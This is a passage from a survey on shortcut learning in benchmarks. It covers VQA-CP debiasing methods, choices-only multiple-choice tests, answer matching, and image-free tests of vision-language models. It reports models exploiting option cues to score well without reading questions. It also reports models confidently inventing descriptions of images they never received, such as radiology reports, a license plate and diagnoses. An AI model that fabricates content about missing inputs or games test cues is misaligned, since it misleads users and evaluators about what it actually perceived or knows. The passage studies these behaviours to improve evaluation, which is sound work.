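VQA-CP also penalizes models for relying on reasonable expectations, such as that bananas are yellow. Agrawal and colleagues accept that these expectations can be useful, and suggest that future models fall back on them when the picture leaves the answer unclear. Their own model, GVQA, uses the question to decide where to look and what kind of answer to give, but takes the answer itself from the picture. GVQA, which builds on SAN, scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, 6.3 points more than SAN, but scored 3.8 points less than SAN on VQA v2.

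### Training against a blind model

Researchers normally use a question-only model to measure how much the questions reveal about the answers. In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) used one to change what a full-input model learns.

Most models for this task turn the question into a list of numbers, its encoding, and combine that with an encoding of the picture. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attached a small blind network to the question encoding and trained it to predict the answer from that alone. At the same time, they adjusted the part of the main model that encodes questions so that the blind network would fail. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the loss of the main model and $L_{\text{blind}}$ that of the blind network. A loss is high when a network gives the right answer a low probability. The blind network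 learns to lower $L_{\text{blind}}$, while the main model learns to lower

$$L_{\text{full}} - \lambda L_{\text{blind}}$$

The question encoder is therefore trained to raise the blind network's loss without hurting the main model too much. In practice, the encoder receives the blind network's gradient with its sign reversed, scaled by the weight $\lambda$.

If $\lambda$ is too high, the encoding loses the information that a "What color" question needs a color as its answer. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) reports a similar failure, in which a model trained this way answered "beach" to a question about an animal. Partly to avoid losing this information, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second training term that favors encodings for which the full model is more certain of its answer than the blind network is. The full model can then still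 use the fact that skies are usually blue, as long as the image makes it more certain of the answer.

With both terms, SAN's score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3%. The score of UpDn, a stronger network that works from the objects detected in a picture, rose from 39.7% to 41.2%. On VQA v2, both networks lost less than one point. UpDn's small overall gain on VQA-CP v2 combined a large rise on yes/no questions, from 42.3% to 65.5%, with a large fall on questions whose answer isn't yes, no or a number, from 46.1% to 35.5%.

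Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, also attach a blind network during training and remove it afterward, but use it to decide how much the main model learns from each example. The blind network gives every possible answer a value between 0 and 1, and the main model's score for that answer is multiplied by this value before the loss is calculated:

$$f_{QM}(v,q) = f(v,q) \odot \sigma\big(nn_q(e_q(q))\big)$$

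Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $e_q$ the question encoder and $nn_q$ the blind network. The function $\sigma$ maps the network's outputs to the range 0 to 1, and $\odot$ denotes multiplication answer by answer.

Cadene and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What color is the banana?", for which the blind network favors "yellow." When the banana is yellow, this preference raises the combined probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 0.22 to 0.06. When the banana is green, the preference lowers the probability of the right answer from about 0.5 to 0.3, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns more from green bananas and less from yellow ones than it would without the blind network.

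RUBi raised the score of Cadene and colleagues' own network on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%, averaged over five training runs. It lowered the network's score on VQA v2 by 1.9 points. On VQA-CP v2, the score rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions.

### High scores from inverted guessing

VQA-CP was designed to test whether a model can cope when the usual answers change between training and test. But anyone who knows how its designers split the questions can roughly predict the change. If "yes" is the most common answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usually the most common answer in the test set.

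*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argues that most methods published for VQA-CP exploited the reversal of answers between its training and test sets, deliberately or not. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers often tuned their methods on the test set, which favors any setting that happens to reverse the training answers. To check that a method did no harm under ordinary conditions, they usually retrained the model on VQA v2, but its answers are more balanced, so reversing them does less visible damage.

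To show how much these practices could hide, Teney and colleagues built a method that guesses at random. It counts how often each answer $a$ follows each question type $t$ in the training set, then picks answers with probability

$$P(a \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}(a,t)}$$

If 80% of the training answers for a question type are "yes" and 20% are "no," the baseline answers "no" 80% of the time. It uses only the question's first few words and never receives the picture. The table compares it with trained models. The last column gives scores on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the usual answers are the same as in training.

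| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| RUBi | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 | 47.1 | – |
| Inverted guessing | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| UpDn with its first choice discarded | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| UpDn with random-picture penalty | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. UpDn's yes/no score nearly doubled when Teney and colleagues discarded its top-ranked answer and used the second.

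The last method in the table most closely resembles the published ones. It pairs training questions with random pictures and penalizes the model for still giving the right answer. When the penalty's strength was tuned on the test set, the method outscored every published method in the comparison but lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, would have missed most of this loss because the method lost only 2.7 points there.

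RUBi improved only on yes/no and number questions, the same types where reversing the training answers helps, though these results don't prove that RUBi works by reversal. Cadene and colleagues show that RUBi answers "no" to 80% of the test questions that ask "Is this person skiing?", while the ordinary model nearly always answers "yes." In this test, that difference could come from using the image or from avoiding the common training answer.

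Some VQA methods train models to look at the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) attributes these methods' gains on VQA-CP to models forgetting the answers that were common in training, not to better use of the picture. Training models to look at random parts of the picture worked at least as well.

Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful under stricter rules. They recommend testing the same trained model on both the test set and questions held out from the training set, and focusing on questions whose answer is not "yes," "no" or a number. On those questions, a mild version of the random-picture penalty raised the score by 2.0 points on the test set and lowered it by 2.3 on the held-out set. They take this as a sign of some real improvement.

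### Rare answers and combined shortcuts

A fairer test would leave the training data unchanged and evaluate questions with unusual answers separately. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, did this with GQA, a dataset of program-generated questions. They compared answers within narrow groups of questions because what counts as unusual depends on the subject. For example, red is a common answer for a rose but a rare one for a violet.

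Using RUBi to stop UpDn from learning the common answers did not help it recognize the rare ones. Its score fell from 42.1% to 35.7% on rare answers and from 49.1% to 40.8% on common ones. Two other methods designed for VQA-CP did worse still. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's blind network in place during the test, the score on rare answers returned to 42.1%.

RUBi's two lead authors, Dancette and Cadène, later worked with Teney to retest it on ordinary VQA v2 data. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette et al., 2021) searched the training set for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words in the question, a few objects in the picture, or both. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It is right 98% of the time in training, but fails when someone asks what sport the field in the background is for.

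They then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDn scored 33.9% on these questions and 63.5% on the whole validation set. RUBi lowered both scores by about 1.7 points. Of the seven training methods they tried, the best raised the score on these questions by only 0.5 points, although all seven had improved UpDn by 5 to 20 points on VQA-CP. The results confirm much of the earlier criticism, and two of RUBi's developers co-wrote the paper.

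Low scores on these questions are only weak evidence that models use the rules, since questions that no simple rule answers correctly may also be harder in other ways, as with the hard subset of SNLI. The models' mistakes are better evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport," "this" and "what" and the picture contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong on 4 of them. UpDn and a newer model, ViLBERT, gave the rule's answer to all 31, including those 4.

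This shortcut depends on the picture as well as the question, so a blind baseline would not have revealed it. The question-only model matched the skateboard rule's answer on none of the 31 questions, and mostly answered "baseball." About 90% of the 1.12 million rules that Dancette and colleagues found combine words with objects. As with the code words that Feng and colleagues hid in SNLI, a model can use all of its input and still take a shortcut. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) finds that expectations can still override what newer vision-language models get from the picture.

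## Multiple-choice exams: answering from the options alone

Many multiple-choice exams for language models have no passage or picture to remove, so a choices-only test removes the question itself. The model has to pick the right answer from the options alone.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an option that stands out without the question. An item in MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the options are numbers with a unit, such as "3.2 J/K." The correct option is "0," with no unit.

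### The first tests on large language models

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave choices-only prompts to Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2. They used three exams with four options per question. ARC covers grade-school science, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions.

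In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam, accuracy from the options alone was significantly higher than always choosing the most common letter would give. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may explain much of that gain.

The researchers then tested three explanations, starting with memorization. They gave the models the question but made the options useless by leaving them blank, omitting them, or replacing all four with the right answer. A model could then find the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy beat the baseline only once, and barely, so it is unlikely that the models had memorized the letters. However, a model that remembered the wording of the right answer rather than the letter would also have failed this test, and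 could still have recognized that wording in a choices-only prompt.

The second explanation is that some options look right or wrong on their own. To test it, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted $m$ of the four options, its score for the item was

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1/4 & \text{if } m = 0 \\ 1/m & \text{if the right option is among the } m \text{ accepted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

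On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they were given one option at a time than when they were given all the options together, which suggests that they also compare options with each other. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, so the individual options may be enough for that benchmark.

The third explanation is that a model can work out the missing question from the options. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy was about the same as with the choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and higher for three of the models on HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 cases, models were also more accurate with their own question than with a random one from the same exam, so the invented questions helped.

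The researchers read 50 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. When Llama 2 had reached a wrong answer, its invented question never matched the original. So the model sometimes recovers the question, but not often enough to explain most of its success.

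### What reasoning adds

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make them better at exploiting the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam. Each model answered with and without seeing the questions, and with and without reasoning. The prompts had no solved examples and included an instruction to use "any strategy necessary."

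Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and exam when the question was present, and in 15 when only the options were. GPT-5 had the highest choices-only score on ARC, at 55.7%. The table gives choices-only accuracy, in percent, for six of the other models.

| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
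| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning adds 2 to 3 points on average here, so most of the success doesn't depend on it. Longer reasoning made little further difference for the three models the researchers checked. Adding "I don't know" as an option never lowered any of these six models' scores by more than 5 points.

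On SuperGPQA, some models that answered without reasoning scored almost as well with only the options as with the question and options together. Their ordinary scores on that exam may therefore come largely from the options. The difference between the two scores was larger when models used reasoning.

The written reasoning also suggests how the models choose. The researchers sorted 180 ARC traces, from both right and wrong answers, by the strategies they contain. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns, guessed the missing question, or used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. On ARC, the odds of a right answer were about half as high when the model used a shallow cue. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

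When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it got the answer wrong, its guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

In one ARC trace, the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model first classifies oil and coal as fossil fuels, trees as living things and aluminum as a metal. It then looks for an option that differs from the other three and finds two, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only inorganic one. No obvious question would single out oil or coal. The model picks trees on the grounds that "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" is a more common question in schools than one about metals. The researchers present this as a case of inferring the original question.

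A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the researchers ran three checks. Models usually kept their answers when reasoning was turned on. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked, but this is an easy test because traces tend to name the chosen option. The most informative check used 42 items altered by, for example, repeating the right option or replacing it with "banana." The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence," which seems right.

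They argue that choices-only success is not always a flaw, because it can require knowledge the exam is meant to test. The model that picked trees had to know which resources are renewable, and students with partial knowledge guess in similar ways. Rudinger had made a related argument with Srikanth about language inference models that succeed without seeing the premise.

This defends the models better than it defends the exams. If a model can answer an item by guessing the question, a right answer doesn't show that it read the question, even if the guess took a lot of knowledge. In the resources example, the guess also relied on knowing what exams tend to ask. If the question had been about metals, the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer.

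The researchers suggest using traces to find items that need repair. In one item, the question is what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

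### Training on the options

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without the question, rather than only prompting existing models. They trained it on the exam's training set if there was one. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test set and scored it on the other half.

| Exam | Guessing | Choices only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
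| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |

Without training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a model has to learn many of the cues in those options from other items. Results from prompting alone can be misleading. With a choices-only prompt, models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better on GoldenSwag.

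Chandak and colleagues describe these accuracies as lower bounds on the share of items a model can solve without the question. That overstates the result, because some right answers are lucky guesses. If the model reliably solved some MMLU items and guessed at random on the rest, a score of 39% would mean it solved about 19% of them. The corresponding figure for MMLU-Pro is about 34%.

### TruthfulQA

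TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was designed for free-form answers, and many of its reference answers paraphrase each other to help with grading. It also has a multiple-choice version with one right answer and several wrong ones. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains that the original scoring for this version compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer. Later users showed models all the options at once, which let the models compare them.

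Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, found two simple rules for answering without the question. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be right. One item has four options: water cannot be turned into wine, miracles allow it, Jesus did it, and it can be done. If the second or third were true, the fourth would be too, so both are eliminated. The second rule is to choose the odd one out, which here is the only option that says water cannot be turned into wine.

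On 256 questions, applying these rules perfectly would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for guessing. When Turner and Kurzeja had a language model apply the rules, it scored 66.6%.

Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has only one wrong answer per question. This rules out both tricks, but the two answers still differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier reached 68.9% on this version using six features of an answer's wording, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time, compared with 6% for false ones. This makes sense for a test of misconceptions, where the truth is often that something doesn't happen.

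The study then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, until the classifier scored 52.2%. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92). The 52.2% score shows only that those six features no longer help much. Given what happened with GoldenSwag, a language model trained on the remaining pairs would be a better check.

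### Harder wrong options

Test makers often respond to high scores by adding more plausible wrong options, or distractors. MMLU-Pro was made by removing easy questions from MMLU and using GPT-4 Turbo to help expand the options from four to ten. This lowers the score expected from guessing, but a model trained to answer from the options alone scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. Their choices-only training also reached 61% on a version of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions and all the options.

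*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared MMLU and MMLU-Pro by prompting 27 models without training them. After correction for guessing, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, though two Mistral models gained more. Reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's. The two studies are compatible if MMLU-Pro's extra distractors share a style that a model has to learn from examples.

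Another change is to replace one option with "none of the above," which is sometimes the right answer. When Raman and colleagues did this, reasoning models' average lead over other models in the choices-only test fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points. One reason is that reasoning models treated the questions as possible tricks and chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time.

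Some test makers now look for weak distractors while writing items. For the Polish benchmark about images in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) revised items that models could often answer without seeing the question, either by changing the options or by asking for a free-form answer.

### Free-form answers

Raman and colleagues found that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points lower when the options were removed and they had to give free-form answers. Guessing explains only part of this gap, because nearly every model still did better with options after the researchers added credit for guessing to its free-form score. Some of the gap may come from grading, since a fixed program checked the free-form answers and could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

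The entropy question shows how options can help even a model that tries to solve the problem. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's entropy change and answered 2.89 J/K. The total change is zero, because in a reversible process the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a solver who sees them has a reason to look for a mistake. Chandak and colleagues observed that models often solve the problem first and try again if their result is not among the options.

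One remedy keeps the multiple-choice format but has the model reason about the question before seeing the options, then name a letter as soon as it gets them. Raman and colleagues found that scores obtained this way are a good guide to free-form performance. The method works only for models that can answer without reasoning, because a model that always reasons before answering can reason again once it has the options.

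Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a model answers the question without seeing the options and a second model decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer. On difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, they measured how well several evaluation methods agreed with a program that checks answers by fixed rules, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a matching model of 1.7 billion parameters, while multiple choice scored 0.26. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored 0.72 when it judged responses without a reference answer and 0.98 when it had one.

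They also graded responses by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and again the matching models agreed with the human grades much more closely than multiple-choice scores did. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was more than 20 points lower with free-form answers than with options, and the best model they tested scored about 60%.

R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the rankings on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond, while several GPT models rose. The choice of matching model did not significantly affect the rankings. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to consider.

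However, many exam questions don't work without their options. Some, such as "Which of the following is correct?", refer directly to the options, and others have several acceptable answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, including a large share of the law, history and psychology questions in MMLU-Pro. Unsuitable questions could therefore account for some of the change in scores on the full exams, so the comparisons above use only questions that people judged specific enough to have a single answer.

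In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) favor improving multiple choice with methods from educational testing over abandoning it. Chandak and colleagues also see a use for it alongside answer matching. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matching model by giving vague answers or several answers at once. If a model did well only under answer matching, that would be a reason to check for this.

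## Current vision-language benchmarks: high scores with no image

The blind networks of 2015 had to learn the VQA dataset's answer patterns in training. Current vision-language models can answer many image questions without that training or the image, and they often give no hint that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray they had not sent, it wrote a structured radiology report that found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro reported that the license plate in a nonexistent photo was BYR 3342, from Texas. Asadi and colleagues call such a description of a missing image a mirage, and they measured how well models score on benchmarks when the images are withheld.

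### Leaving out the image without comment

The tests covered GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has exam questions from 30 academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos. The other three are biomedical. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA asks about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level clinical questions.

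In this test-time ablation, each model answered every benchmark's questions twice with the same prompt, once with the images and once without. Even in the run without images, the prompt included instructions to answer based on the image and, for multiple-choice questions, to select exactly one answer.

Asadi and colleagues then divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The ratio averaged 70 to 80% per model and 60 to 99% per benchmark. They also report that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, so the ratio was always above 50%.

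### Correcting the ratio for guessing

The ratio gives a model credit for lucky guesses, and the credit is largest on a yes-or-no benchmark such as VQA-RAD.

Asadi and colleagues give exact results for three of the models on three of the benchmarks, enough to calculate nine retained shares. The table uses a chance level of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four in the version they used.

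| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
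| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The ratios average 0.63 and the retained shares average 0.47. The effect is smaller after the correction, but these models still keep nearly half of their above-chance accuracy without the images.

The claim about every combination of model and benchmark is false even before the correction. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. After the correction, four of the nine shares are below one half.

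Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may have been less able to answer from the text alone, or may have declined to answer more often despite the instruction to choose an answer. Either way, the scores with images would not have shown this difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of these three benchmarks has an average ratio above 0.64 across the three models, so the 99% must come from another benchmark, probably VQA-RAD, since Asadi and colleagues place the medical benchmarks at the upper end of the range. Guessing would not explain a ratio that high. If a model scored 70% on yes-or-no questions with the images and 69.3% without them, its retained share would still be 0.97 after subtracting the 50% expected from guessing.

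Guessing matters more for ratios in the middle of the range. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAW-BENCH*, recorded 786 videos with smart glasses and wrote 2,071 multiple-choice questions about the wearer's position, movements and surroundings. GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% with the video and 31.3% without it. The ratio is 0.76, as high as the averages in the Mirage study. But always giving the most common answer scores 29.6%, so the retained share is

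$$\frac{31.3 - 29.6}{41.0 - 29.6} \approx 0.16$$

The low share reflects only what GPT-5.2 could do without training on the benchmark's questions. The questions follow a fixed protocol, so a model trained on some of them might learn to predict the answers to others, as happened with VSI-Bench's templates.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In a retrained ablation for the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with their answers. On the held-out test questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

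This is strong evidence that a model can learn to predict the answers from patterns in ReXVQA's questions and options. Some of these patterns may be medically sensible, such as which findings are common, and others may come from how the questions were made.

The result is weak evidence about the multimodal models, which may not have used the same patterns. It is also a poor comparison with the radiologists, because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and they had not. The blind network of 2015 had a similar advantage over people.

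A more useful comparison would be a vision-language model trained on the same 100,000 questions with the X-rays included. Its score would show how much the images can add once a model has learned the patterns in the text. Without that model, there is no suitable full-input score for calculating the retained share.

### Telling the model to guess

Test makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when the image was removed without telling it, on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried.

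The results by subject suggest that this was not just noise. GPT-5.1 did better with silent removal in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, did better with the instruction to guess in 5, and tied in 2. If the two prompts worked equally well, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told that the image is missing and asked to guess, but also uses patterns that people can't easily spot when it behaves as if an image were present. The drop in accuracy fits this account but doesn't establish it. The comparison covers only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the prompts differed in more than whether they said the image was missing.

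Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The name adds little information about the question, so the higher scores suggest that the model had learned something about the benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues suspect that it had picked up the benchmarks' typical patterns and perhaps some leaked test questions. All the prompts in their main experiment named the benchmark, which probably raised the scores without images somewhat.

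A cautious model fails some questions it could have answered, so a test maker who only asks for a guess will underestimate how many can be answered without the image. Test makers would do better to try several prompts, including one that doesn't mention that the image is missing, and to treat a question as suspect if the model answers it correctly under any of them.

### Models that notice the missing image

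For a user whose upload has failed, however, the best reply is that there is no image, even if the model could have guessed correctly.

To see how often models reply this way, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without images or further instructions. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of a model's replies did neither. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as is common in tests of such models, most models confidently described the missing image 90 to 100% of the time.

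The same models flagged the missing image more often in their chat interfaces than through a programming interface. But adding a line that gave the number of attachments as 1 made the chat versions about as unreliable as the others. An automated system could easily include such a line even if the file was lost. When Gemini 3 Pro got this line and a request to diagnose a missing medical image, it named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, more often than it called the image normal or withheld a diagnosis.

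In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 newer models with and without the images in their benchmark, SEE. Its 1,116 questions are about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images. Of the 31,248 replies without images, 2,888 (9.2%) mentioned that the image was missing and gave no answer.

Three models, Grok 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave more than half of those replies. Each gave one for about half of the questions, while the other 25 models averaged 4.4%. The rate was 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and zero for Claude Opus 5. It was 15% for OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behavior can change considerably between releases.

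A low rate doesn't prove that a model failed to detect that the image was missing. The prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format, and Han and colleagues counted a guess with a warning attached as an ordinary answer. Some of the questions can also be answered from their text alone, so answering them is reasonable.

### Refusals, weak models and hard questions

The 28 models gave 11,102 correct answers on SEE with images and 6,570 without them. Their average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0%, a ratio of 0.59, which is close to the average of the nine ratios from the Mirage study. SEE mixes multiple-choice and open questions, so its chance level is hard to determine, but subtracting any chance level from both accuracies would lower the ratio.

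The average hides large differences between models. The ones below received the same questions in both runs, apart from the images. (For ten other models, there were small differences in the wording or format.)

| Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Withheld answer because image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.57 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 0.37 | 48.0% |
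| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 0.36 | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 0.55 | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 0.35 | 51.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 25.3% | 21.5% | 0.85 | 1.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.96 | 0.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are almost equally accurate with images, and the gap in their scores without images is largely a difference in willingness to answer. Han and colleagues count a withheld answer as wrong, which makes Astra seem to depend on images far more than Argon does. On the 580 questions where Astra did not withhold its answer for lack of an image, it got about 38% right. These questions were probably easier to answer from the text, so this doesn't show that Astra would have beaten Argon if forced to guess. The Mirage study's instruction to select an answer avoids much of the problem with withheld answers, but it also discourages models from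 saying that the image is missing, which is the reply a user would want.

The ratios at the bottom of the table are high for a different reason. Intern-S1 Pro gained almost nothing from the images, so removing them lowered its score by less than one point. Its ratio of 0.96 reflects a weakness of the model, since stronger models had much lower ratios on the same questions. The retained share has the same limitation, so the best model for judging a benchmark is the available one that scores highest with full input.

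Even Argon's 31.4% is high for a benchmark whose makers had removed or revised questions that they found answerable from the text.

Removing the images lowered scores by a larger proportion on *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,466 image questions from Korean exams and competitions. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4%, and GPT-5 Mini from 21.3% to 9.8%. These results appear to be for a hard subset of 627 questions, since the scores with images match those for that subset.

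About four fifths of the full benchmark's questions are multiple choice with one right answer. If the subset has a similar mix and these questions have four options, guessing would score about 20%. Gemini's retained share would then be close to zero, although its ratio is 0.45. GPT-5 Mini's share would be meaningless because the model scored near chance even with the images.

The scores without images are low partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that several models had answered wrongly with the image. Such questions tend to be hard with or without the image, and tempting wrong options can push a model below chance. The 25-point drop in Gemini's score when the images are removed is therefore better evidence that the images matter than its low score without them.

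Lee and colleagues also read the 60 questions that GPT-5 Mini had answered correctly without the image. In some, the text gave all the important conditions and the image only illustrated them. In others, the model could rule out options using general knowledge or reconstruct a standard diagram from the form of the question. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

### When the image is there but makes no difference

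These results describe what models do without the image. To find out whether a model uses an image it is given, researchers have to change the image or examine the model's internals.

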